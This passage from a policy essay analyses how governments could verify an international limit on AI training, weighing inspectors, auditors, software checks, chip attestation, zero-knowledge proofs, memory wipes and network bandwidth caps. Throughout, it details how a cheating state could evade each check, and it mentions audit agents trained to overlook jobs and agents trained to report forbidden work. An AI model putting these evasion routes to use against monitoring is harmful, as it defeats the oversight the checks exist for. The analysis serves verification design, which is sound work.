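The numbers matter because each additional person is another chance of exposure. If *n* people know the secret and each has an independent chance *q* of giving it away, the chance that at least one does is

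1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| People who know | Exposure if *q* is 1% | Exposure if *q* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (Gemini's contributors) | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 287 (GPT-4's contributors) | 94% | 25% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 57% | 8% |
| 20 (a small, largely automated team) | 18% | 2% |

The values of *q* are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a state project. Assuming independence overstates the chance of a leak, because people who work under the same threats will tend to stay silent together. The table still shows how much the argument depends on loyalty. A project the size of GPT-4's is almost certain to leak if *q* is 1%, but if *q* is 0.1%, its chance of exposure is barely above the illustrative 20% threshold for deterrence.

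Automated AI research pushes the project towards the bottom row. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it could make these methods less effective, but expect some people to remain, including managers, overseers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Many of those people could work on a secret run without knowing it. For example, a technician can replace a failed power supply without knowing what the server was computing. A covert team that starts from an existing model also skips much of the work that the 287 people did. The first premise was fairly strong for a frontier model developed from scratch in 2023, but is weak for a small team with capable AI agents continuing to train a model it already has.

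Baker and colleagues raise the idea of requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse forbidden work and report it to the verifier. A cheating government would need someone to remove that behaviour, which would add people to the conspiracy, but perhaps only one or two.

Defeating other checks would also require specialists. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, with perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. A verifier could try to interview most of these researchers, though a government's own experts may not be on any public list.

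### Reading the code

An auditor who can read every file in a company's repository still has to establish that the chips ran that code. The telemetry comes from the company's own machines, so a company colluding with its government can write false logs or run a forbidden training job under the name of a permitted one. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a verifier as an unsolved research problem. To check that the records match what the chips ran, auditors would have to rerun samples of the work, a technical method with its own difficulties.

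Inspectors and auditors would also have far too much to read. AI agents can help with the volume, but Choussat and Khoja would let auditors use the company's own agents, which is risky because the company could have trained them to overlook certain jobs. Outside agents are safer for the verifier, but they would worry the company more because they would retain everything they read. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent's memory, unlike a human auditor's, can be erased afterwards.

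Deception takes more work when auditors have broad access, because a cheater has to keep job records, messages, code changes and employees' stories consistent for months, under questions it cannot predict. Auditors would probably catch a company that was cheating without its government's knowledge. If the government planned the deception before the auditors arrived, their best hope is that maintaining the false record involves more people and one of them makes a mistake.

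### Sites that stay closed

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that a classified site would not be open to inspectors, and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. A defender of the proposal replied that chip tracking would reveal any large stock of chips, and that refusing access would itself justify sanctions or sabotage. He or she compared this to uranium enrichment, where states that shut out IAEA inspectors face pressure that can extend to destroying the facility.

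The comparison holds only if the other side can find the site, and chips are easier to hide than enrichment plants. Threatening an attack also replaces verification with coercion. Few governments would believe a threat to bomb or sabotage a data centre in a nuclear-armed country because it might be training a model.

Closed sites would be a problem even if both governments declared them honestly. If the invented country exempts one of its 20 sites for military work, inspectors cannot check 50,000 chips, which is five times its hidden stock and enough for more than 6 × 10^26 operations a year. It would be better to move ordinary AI work out of military facilities and keep the exempt stock very small. Scher and Thiergart estimate that separating AI data centres from sensitive military sites would take one to two years, so an interim agreement would have to begin with some large exemptions.

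China may find this kind of openness especially difficult. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, Friedman argues that the Chinese state is good at directing firms and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure of military-linked activity. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and could challenge the inspections in court.

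### Inspectors as spies

How much an inspector can learn depends on the job. An inspector who counts chips sees the layout of a hall, its equipment and the cables between machines, which is largely what the agreement requires them to see. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an inspector using only human senses is exceedingly unlikely to pick up highly sensitive information in a data centre. American and Soviet inspectors worked at more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

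Choussat and Khoja use the same history to defend whole-lab inspection, arguing that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Shenzhen and Silicon Valley. But the warhead inspectors did not read the weapons designers' correspondence. An auditor with access to a company's code and messages can learn its training methods, unreleased research and computer security weaknesses.

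They reply that these secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and spyware can arrive in purchased hardware. This is partly right, since an inspection does no harm if it reveals only what a rival already knows. But an auditor gets the complete record legally and can ask its creators to explain it, while a spy takes risks to get fragments and may not know whether they are genuine. The side with the better methods would lose more, and what the other side learned would shorten its breakout time if the agreement collapsed. Read-only access should therefore at least exclude model weights.

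Governments also fear that inspectors could misuse information unrelated to the agreement. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he thought they might expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. To outsiders, such obstruction looks much like hiding a weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Friedman favours starting with managed access to declared civilian clusters, where inspectors see only agreed areas and records. Both arrangements would protect secrets better than whole-lab inspection, but under managed access the company could keep the most revealing records outside the agreed limits.

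### Staff for 20 sites

*Verification for International AI Governance* says that physically checking every chip repeatedly would be infeasible. It would instead limit inspectors to an initial check, random visits, and further checks after repairs or when the verifier has a specific suspicion. The estimate below adds a permanent watch on each site and auditors in the AI companies. All its assumptions are illustrative.

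| Work | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Watching doors and cameras | Four posts per site, day and night; five people to fill each post | 400 |
| Checking chips and repairs | Four people per site | 80 |
| Auditing companies | Five companies with 1,000 technical staff each; one auditor per 20 staff | 250 |
| Interviews | Two a year for each of the 5,000 staff; four hours of inspectors' time each | 30 |
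| Interpreters, lawyers, security and managers | One for every four people above | 190 |
| Total | | 950 |

At $300,000 a person, a staff of about 950 would cost about $285 million a year. Each year's cost would equal 0.7% of the value of the declared chips. The number of auditors is the least certain figure. One auditor for every five technical staff would raise the total to about 1,900 people and $570 million a year. Having two posts per site instead of four would lower the total from 950 people to 700. Combining the 20 sites into ten would cut staff by the same number, but moving half a million chips would take much longer than hiring guards.

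The guards are also the easiest to recruit. Auditors must understand current training code, speak the other country's language and have no ties to a competitor, and each government would want to vet the people it lets in. Writing the rules would also take time, since the inspection protocol for START I was 500 pages long. With a short agreement on access, inspectors could probably begin counting and sealing chips at the largest sites within two months and cover all 20 within six. Putting a full team of company auditors in place would more likely take a year.

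## Software monitoring on existing chips

An auditor who reads a company's job records has to trust the machines that wrote them. Software monitoring is meant to reduce the need for that trust. It uses code that runs on the prover's existing chips and produces evidence the verifier can check. It needs no new devices on the racks, so a country could deploy parts of it as a software update. The basic difficulty is that the prover owns the machines and can alter whatever runs on them.

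### Code on the prover's machines

A monitoring program gets its readings from the operating system, which gets them from a driver, which gets them from the chip's firmware, the built-in code that starts and controls the chip. Anyone who controls a lower layer can feed false readings to the layers above. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its own use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The chip's maker keeps the firmware's code closed, so a verifier cannot easily check that layer either.

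A signature from the owner adds little because a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for checking commercial AI services. Readings from outside the chip, such as power draw, are harder to forge, but an operator can still shape them. In an informal demonstration in 2026, a programmer had an AI model write a real training run whose power graph traced the outline of a reclining man.

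Useful software checks depend on something the chip's owner cannot easily fake, such as a calculation with only one right answer, a secret key inside the chip, a mathematical proof, or the limits of a machine's memory and speed.

### Recomputing a random sample

For recomputation, the prover keeps a record of every piece of work, including the input, model, output and software version. At regular intervals, it sends the verifier a hash of the new records. The hash doesn't reveal the records, but any later change to them would produce a different hash. The verifier waits until it has the hash before randomly choosing which records to check, because a prover that knew the sample in advance could falsify the others. A separate server then reruns the chosen work from the recorded input and compares the results.

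If the verifier recomputes a share *s* of the records and the prover has falsified *k* of them, the chance that every false record escapes is

(1 − *s*)^*k*.

With one record in 10,000 recomputed (*s* = 0.0001) and 50,000 false records, the chance is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%.

Suppose each record in the invented country covers one hour of work on an eight-chip server. The country's 125,000 servers produce three million records a day, and the verifier recomputes 300 of them. A secret training run on 10,000 declared chips occupies 1,250 servers, so it produces 1,250 false records an hour.

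| Length of the secret run | False records | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,250 | 88% |
| 8 hours | 10,000 | 37% |
| 40 hours | 50,000 | 0.7% |
| 80 hours | 100,000 | 0.005% |

If checking ran at the same speed as the original work, it would keep only about 100 chips busy, which would cost $1.75 million a year to rent. The cost could be lower because checking is often three to five times faster than generating. A model must generate text one token at a time, but a checker already has the whole text and can process many tokens at once, as with the output-checking method *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

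A match proves that the stated model turns the stated input into the stated output. The verifier must still check that the model is approved, which it can do with a list of hashes of approved weights. A newer proposal would replace the list with a limit on the size of each job. A million-token request is only about 2 megabytes of input, but to reproduce one training step of a very large model, the server would also need the current weights and the rest of the training state, some 10 to 20 terabytes. Requiring every output to be reproducible from a fixed model and a few megabytes of input could therefore exclude large-scale training without the verifier reading the code.

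Recomputation can expose the weights, the inference code and customers' prompts, because the server needs all three. A reader of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* called sharing weights with an adversary "a tough ask". A reply mentioned research on splitting a model into a small private part and a large part that is useless without it, so that the verifier would need to recompute only the private part. Scher and Thiergart would put the server in a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order". Network taps also raise the question of who runs the server.

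### Making results repeatable

The comparison is only useful if an honest rerun gives the same result, and on AI chips it often doesn't. The chips round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but computes 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010.

AI services process many customers' requests together in batches. *Detent* (2026) explains that the software chooses its calculation routines partly by batch size, and that these routines group additions differently. The same request can therefore get a slightly different result when the service is busy. If the difference changes one token, the rest of the answer may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one large model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, although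 it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

One response is to tolerate the noise. Karvonen and colleagues have the prover and the verifier use the same random seed when choosing tokens. More than 98% of the tokens then match, and the rest usually have only two or three plausible alternatives. The method detects a switch to coarser 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But a cheater could hide information in the remaining mismatches.

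That gap matters because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, argues that a cheater could produce the attempts on declared chips and calculate the new weights at a hidden site. The hidden site would need only the most informative attempts, which might fit within a 1% mismatch that the verifier ignored as noise. Clymer wants the tolerated mismatch below 0.01%. A commenter on the post replies that the cheater would need unrealistic control to use all of the noise, so simple recomputation might already be good enough.

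The operator could instead use routines that always add in the same order. Reports of the cost vary widely:

- Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites a loss of about 20% of throughput with routines from Thinking Machines Lab, a US AI company.
- In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatability forced its whole batch onto slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%.
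- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes repeatable routines with "minimal performance overhead".
- Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, give 1.6–8.2% for training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

Each 1% of lost speed would cost the invented country $175 million a year. A 20% loss would cost $3.5 billion, and keeping the annual cost below $400 million would mean losing no more than about 2.3%. DeepSeek's figure is the most relevant to a large developer because its engineers wrote routines for their own model. Repeatable results also make faults easier to find, which gave them a reason to do this work apart from arms control. Smaller operators with older software could see losses closer to the higher figures.

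Cankaya's experiments suggest that recording the conditions would add less overhead than changing the routines. With the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips all fixed, two widely used inference programs gave bit-for-bit identical results every time. The exception was a small group of routines for compressed models, which add numbers in an unpredictable order and which an operator can avoid. The only condition that kept changing during normal service was the batch size, and recording it adds one whole number to the log per step.

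Exact matching would also remove the excuse that a mismatch was only noise. It can reveal undeclared work inside a batch, because the extra work changes the batch size, which often changes the rounding. However, Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, so this check could miss some undeclared work. Exact matching would also require the recomputing server to keep every old version of the software libraries for as long as the verifier could ask about it, because major updates shifted a model's internal values by 1–5%.

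The verifier might not need the same chips. Cankaya built a program that reproduces the arithmetic of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. *Hawkeye* (2026) does the same for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. This emulation is far too slow for routine checks, but a government could run it on processors it made itself to settle a disputed result.

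### Chips that sign statements

With attestation, the verifier trusts the chip maker instead of the owner. The maker puts a secret key into each chip and publishes the means to check its signatures. When the machine starts, its security circuits hash the firmware and the program it loads. The verifier then sends a new random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old reply, and the machine signs that number together with the hashes. If the signature is valid and the hashes match approved software, the verifier knows that a chip holding a genuine key started with that software.

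Someone still has to read the approved software to make sure it cannot train models. The firmware could also hash the weights each chip loads. A few thousand distinct sets of weights across a country would suggest inference, while a constant stream of new ones would suggest training. Only the chip maker could issue that firmware, though.

According to Song, a verifier has to trust the maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks. Each country would find it harder to trust a maker based in the other. Washington might accept Nvidia's signature on a statement from a data centre in China, since Nvidia has no obvious reason to help Beijing cheat. Beijing could hardly accept the same signature from a data centre in Texas, because the US government might secretly compel Nvidia to sign false statements. With Huawei's chips, such as those at Horinger, Washington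 would have to trust a company under the Chinese government's control.

Even a trustworthy maker cannot protect a chip indefinitely once a hostile state owns it. The state can take chips to a laboratory and try to extract their keys, and researchers with fewer resources than a state have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves. The state could use a stolen key to sign statements about work that never happened. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking the chips' statements to tamper-evident cameras and access logs. Cameras would make it harder to remove a chip unnoticed, but a state could attack another chip of the same model elsewhere and look for a flaw that works on all of them.

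I would use attestation between these two governments only alongside other evidence for each claim. It could catch a company deceiving both of them, and it would raise the technical skill a state needs to cheat.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing some of the numbers in it. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The prover can later prove that those weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. If the commitment belongs to an approved model, the verifier learns that the answer is legitimate without receiving the weights.

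The proof turns the calculation into equations, which the prover combines into polynomials that equal zero everywhere only if every step is right. The verifier tests these polynomials at random points. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree *d* that is not zero everywhere equals zero at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation passes a single test with probability at most *d*/*N* if there are *N* points to choose from. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its test points from about 2^124 possibilities, and its total chance of accepting a false proof is about 1 in 2^103.

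The verifier therefore needs to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the chips or their maker. The software is the weaker of the two. In other zero-knowledge systems, programmers have left some steps of the computation without a matching equation, so false statements could pass the check.

The standard objection to these proofs has been that they require too much computation. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at around 500,000 times the original work. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. In an informal 2026 experiment, proving the exact rounded arithmetic of tiny models took more than a million times as long as the original calculation.

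The experimenter argued that sampling could make even that overhead tolerable. If a country reserves 0.1% of its computing for proofs, and each proof takes a million times as much computing as the work it checks, the country can prove one token in a billion. A cheater could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before getting caught. At a few bytes each, those tokens would carry only a few gigabytes of secret data.

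Specialists replied that each token depends on all the text before it, so a proof that starts from the prompt has to cover every earlier token as well. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, each proof would take about 10,000 times more computation. The experimenter responded by proposing that the prover also commit to the intermediate values that a model stores about earlier text, so that one step could be proved from those values alone. But each false step could then hide about 30 kilobytes instead of a few bytes, and a billion steps could carry 30 terabytes. That is enough to hold a trillion-parameter model 30 times over at one byte per weight, though the experimenter did not think it was too bad.

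Newer systems have made much of this exchange obsolete. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times among those whose designers gave a baseline. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Song and Solberg both describe, works on a 400-billion-parameter model and hides its weights.

| System | Cost relative to the original work | Longest context | Hides the weights? |
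|---|---|---|---|
| Informal experiment | Over 1,000,000 times | Very short | Yes |
| FlashProve | About 71–93 times | 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 41–50 times | 16,384 tokens | No |

The baselines differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. If proving an answer takes 90 times as much computing as producing it, 0.1% of a country's computing could prove about one answer in 90,000. A cheater would then have a 95% chance of getting caught within 270,000 false answers, even if each proof covered the whole answer. Long contexts remain a problem because some of the work grows with the square of the text's length. That part is already about half of the total at 16,384 tokens, according to Solberg, and AI agents often work with much longer texts.

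Both systems also generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers instead of the rounded arithmetic that chips normally use. The operator would have to serve that version to everyone. In Solberg's main test, its most likely token matched the original's 86% of the time, though whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests.

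Song's design checks random blocks of the work and allows for rounding, so providers can keep using normal arithmetic. This makes it easier to deploy, but with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. The default may be enough for a customer checking whether a service has substituted a cheaper model, but it would be far too loose for a treaty.

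### Accounting for spare capacity

All the methods so far check work that the prover has declared. The verifier can limit undeclared work on the same chips by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. Clymer suggests rerunning a sample of jobs, measuring the computing or memory they need, and scaling up to all the declared jobs. The remaining capacity is the most that a secret job could have used.

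Clymer thinks the declared work should account for more than 95% of capacity, on the assumption that a cheater may already have about 5% of its chips in hidden sites, so a similar amount of secret work on declared chips would add little. In the invented country, though, the hidden share is 1%. Leaving 5% of the declared chips unexplained would mean 50,000 chips, five times the hidden stock. The verifier would have to account for 99% of declared capacity to keep the unexplained share as small as the hidden stock.

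Ordinary inference makes that difficult because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. Many chips are also less busy at night. A proof of work would occupy the unused capacity by requiring the chips to solve useless problems whose answers the verifier can check. This would use electricity, and could slow the real service if both need the same circuits.

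Proofs of memory may suit inference better. The approved model takes up part of the chip's memory, and the prover must fill the rest with random-looking data. The verifier repeatedly asks for pieces of that data and allows too little time to recompute them. A reader of Clymer's post suggested that just checking for the registered weights could leave too little memory for the extra data that training needs.

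*Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification* (December 2025) tries to work out what software checks could guarantee. It sketches a protocol in which a machine proves it is doing almost nothing by keeping 99% of its memory full. The prover might cheat by moving the data to a disk or handing the calculations to another processor, so the time limit has to be shorter than either would take. The author had not tested the protocol on an H100 and left links between chips out of the model. A version that allows useful computation relies on encrypted programs, which would be impractically slow.

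The author also doubted that the approach was worthwhile, because the two governments could instead switch the chips off or move them to a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each one together. This is a good objection for a small stock of chips. But moving a million chips to Greenland would take much longer than installing software, and the joint technicians could just as well work at the existing sites.

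### Wiping memory

Training builds up information because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A memory wipe destroys that information. The prover overwrites all of the machine's memory and storage, shows that it has done so, and reloads only approved weights.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a short seed, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. Each number depends on earlier ones, so replacing a discarded number means repeating many calculations. The verifier then asks for numbers from random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer. The processor in the test could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, but replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536. A correct answer on time therefore shows that the number was in memory,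 taking up space that nothing else could use.

The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, where they wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. They then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and scaled the results up to Nvidia's newer GB200. Wiping one GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes without its disks, but could take more than 24 hours with them.

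The 24-hour figure is extrapolated from one disk, and nobody has wiped a full rack. The engineers filled a 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged 160 megabytes a second over the whole drive. At that rate, filling the disks of a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about a day. Writing to several disks at once could be much faster, and Amodo Design plans to try it.

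Amodo Design expects to reduce the data that survives the wipe to less than 1 gigabyte, mainly the parts of the operating system that must keep running. An outside estimate based on its figures is more than 100 terabytes per rack. That estimate assumes that Amodo Design's figures are per disk, not per rack, and that the prover has reprogrammed its disks to reach the spare storage they normally hide from the computer. Removing disks from the racks would avoid the dispute and most of the delay. The racks could then load approved weights from a separate store after each wipe.

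Clymer sets a much stricter target, with wipes every few minutes that cover more than 99.99% of memory. A 1-gigabyte model would fit into about 0.005% of the memory of 100 modern chips, so even a small unwiped remainder could hold one. Wipes that take 43 minutes cannot meet that schedule. Daily wipes in the invented country would take up 3% of the chips' time and cost about $520 million a year. Weekly wipes would cost $75 million a year, but a site of 50,000 chips could complete about 1.2 × 10^25 operations between wipes. A wipe would not destroy anything the site had already sent elsewhere, so its value depends on limits on outgoing data.

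All machines that can exchange data must also be wiped together, or the prover could move its secret files from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

### Work that never reaches the log

Suppose the invented country keeps perfect records for 950,000 of its declared chips and trains a model on the other 50,000 without recording anything. Every record the verifier selects is genuine, so the number of false records *k* in the sampling formula is zero, and sampling misses the violation at any rate. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. Song explains that such a proof shows that the provider has a valid calculation but doesn't show which chips performed it.

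Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that the prover's commitments must be checked against independent evidence, because a prover can otherwise produce consistent records of work that its chips never did. Their design collects this evidence with devices that capture the traffic between machines. Inspectors cost less but provide only a partial check. If they have counted 50,000 chips at a site and the log covers only 45,000, the owner has to explain the other 5,000.

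The cheater could instead declare those 5,000 chips idle, but a power meter may show that they are using too much power. The cheater could also claim that the chips are serving customers, but the false records would need real answers to pass recomputation, and those take about as much compute to produce as honest ones. Or the cheater could exaggerate how long the honest work takes and use the spare time for hidden work. Running the same jobs on a reference machine would limit that exaggeration.

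Software monitoring is therefore most useful against covert cheating when inspectors are already on site. It turns a vague suspicion about how a company uses its chips into specific claims that inspectors can test.

### Lead time and cost

Clymer estimated that strong versions of recomputation, memory wiping and proofs of work or memory might each take around a year to implement, and at first said it was unclear whether any were feasible at short notice. But a later note on the post says that recomputation and proof of memory are probably workable, and that prototypes of some of the measures are expected within months. The costs below are for the invented country. The lead times are rough guesses, except the one for attestation, which is the *Beyond Training* estimate for a domestic mandate.

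| Method | Lead time | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed logs | 1–3 months | Storage and engineers' time |
| Recomputing 0.01% of records | About a year | $1.75 million, plus $175 million for each 1% of lost speed |
| Attestation | 2–3 years | Mostly engineers' time |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, using 0.1% of chips | More than a year | $17.5 million, plus any loss of quality |
| Daily memory wipes, without disks | A year or more | $520 million |

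Hashed logs are worth starting first because the verifier can check them later. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, so a government could hand over hashes from the first month and reveal the records behind a random sample of them a year later, when a recomputing server is ready. Anyone considering falsifying a record today would have to account for that later check, and refusing to reveal a record could itself count as a violation.

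This would require little storage. Clymer estimates from Google's traffic that a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s takes in roughly 20 kilobytes of text a second. That comes to about 17 terabytes a day for the hypothetical country's million chips. The operators would also have to keep every approved model and software version, and record batch sizes from the beginning, since nobody could reconstruct them a year later.

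## Cutting or slowing the links between chips

A limit on the links between chips applies to every job, including jobs the operator doesn't log. If groups of chips cannot exchange data fast enough to train a large model together, the verifier needs to know less about what each group is computing.

### Why training needs fast links

In large-scale training, many groups of chips usually each hold a full copy of the model and average their gradients after every step. The gradients contain one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. During inference, each copy only needs to receive the user's text and return the answer, so the copies don't need to exchange data with one another.

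Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed for training and inference using Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. Each training step took 6.2 seconds, in which a group had to send about 812 gigabytes of gradients and receive the same amount, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. The same group would need only about 85 kilobytes a second to take in text for inference, roughly 1.5 million times less.

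The gap is smaller for newer systems because they serve text faster. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by MIRI's technical governance team, made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Training it with ten-second steps would need about 134 gigabytes a second each way. A rack of 72 chips serving it at full speed would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, still roughly 100,000 times less.

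AI data centres have two networks between racks. The backend network carries gradients and connects to nearly every chip. SemiAnalysis reports that H100 clusters generally give each chip a link of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. A 72-chip rack with such links could exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with its neighbours. Training uses so much of this capacity that chips spend an average of 30% of their time waiting for the network, according to a figure cited by AMD (2025). The frontend network connects the machines to storage and the internet, and carries prompts, answers and model files. Links faster than either network join the chips inside a server or rack, and the proposals below leave those in place.

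### Removing one network and capping the other

The AI Futures Project proposes physically removing the backend network. On its own, that would not slow training much, because the frontend is fast too. At a rough guess of 1 terabyte a second per rack, it could carry the gradients of a one-trillion-parameter model in about a second, at one byte per parameter. The frontend therefore needs a cap that lets text through but holds gradients back. At 10 megabytes a second, the same transfer takes

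10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

An inspector can see that the backend cables are gone and the empty ports are sealed, and cameras can be used to monitor the ports in case anyone reconnects the cables. A speed cap is harder to see, so Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment with a physical switch that allows either 1 megabit or 400 gigabits a second. The inspector can check the switch's position and time the transfer of a test file. For example, a 1-gigabyte file should take 100 seconds at 10 megabytes a second.

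The fast setting is necessary because loading Llama through a 1-megabit link would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let operators use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer option, which is to send models through a server that the verifier trusts and that forwards only approved weights.

Each government might suspect that the other had rigged the limiting devices. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design, suggests installing two devices in series, one made by each side. The slower device then sets the speed, so a secret fast mode in only one of them would be useless.

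The cheater could also bypass the cap with a hidden radio. The speed of a 5G phone, about 500 megabits a second, could be enough for some distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart propose metal enclosures that block radio signals. A simpler way around the cap is to carry disks between racks. A technician who moves one 10-terabyte disk an hour transfers an average of 2.8 gigabytes a second, 280 times the cap of 10 megabytes a second, so the cameras have to cover the servers as well as the cables.

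Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention as support for the idea. It uses a data processing unit to cap the data rate of each tray, a removable drawer of computing equipment within a rack. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes this unit as a programmable network processor between a machine's network port and its main processor. The verifier would have to make sure the owner could not reprogram it. Tray limits also add up, so a rack with 18 trays, each capped at 1 megabyte a second, could still send 18 megabytes a second.

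*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates five methods by whether governments could install them securely with a year's notice. Only removing the interconnect and limiting bandwidth get a plain yes. Recomputation and proofs of work or memory get a "probably", and memory wipes get a "maybe impractical". The summary table gives the achievable bandwidth cap as 100 kilobits a second, but the paper's reasoning supports 100 kilobytes. A cap of 100 kilobits (12.5 kilobytes) would be below the 20 kilobytes a second that Clymer estimates an average rack already takes in.

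### Tests on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether training and inference can be told apart by their network traffic. They joined two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud with a 100-gigabit link. Each machine had two Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. They trained two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, and ran finished models that generated text, images and five-second videos. A program on each machine recorded the traffic.

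| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with rare exchanges | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. Loading a model briefly exceeded any sensible limit, but all other traffic during normal inference stayed below 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore set their alarm threshold at that rate and added another alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

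The training with rare exchanges used DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the machines average the changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the run still triggered the alarm. A hard cap of 1 megabyte a second would have slowed the run but not stopped it, since sending 100 gigabytes at that rate takes about 28 hours. The ordinary run probably took about 80 minutes, judging by its traffic, so the cheater's run would have taken about 20 times as long.

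These results support the basic difference in traffic but provide little evidence about a determined cheater at full scale. Real services use dozens of chips per model and optimisations the test left out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the prover's machines. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send data between readings until the hourly alarm went off. They did not test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights.

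### Training that rarely communicates

A cheater can reduce traffic by exchanging updates less often and compressing each one. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart assumed that each method could cut traffic a hundredfold. Together, they would bring Llama's 131 gigabytes a second down to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart set their limit at 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second so that even training with both methods would be about a hundred times slower.

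Developers have since trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, across 20 groups of chips. Each group trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed its updates by a factor of 146, compared with 32-bit numbers. For a one-trillion-parameter model, the same compression would shrink each update from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second. If each step took ten seconds, the chips would compute for five minutes and then wait 46 minutes, so training would run about ten times slower.

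A tenfold slowdown would still allow a lot of training. The hypothetical country's million declared chips could do as much training as 100,000 chips at full speed, ten times as many as the 10,000 it has hidden. The cap would have to slow training a hundredfold to make the declared chips no more useful to a cheater than the hidden ones.

| Cap per group of chips | Full update (1 terabyte) | Compressed update (27 gigabytes) | Slowdown |
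|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 2.2 hours | 3.7 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | 10 times |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 12 days | 7.6 hours | 90 times |
| 0.1 MB/s (Clymer) | 116 days | 3.2 days | 900 times |

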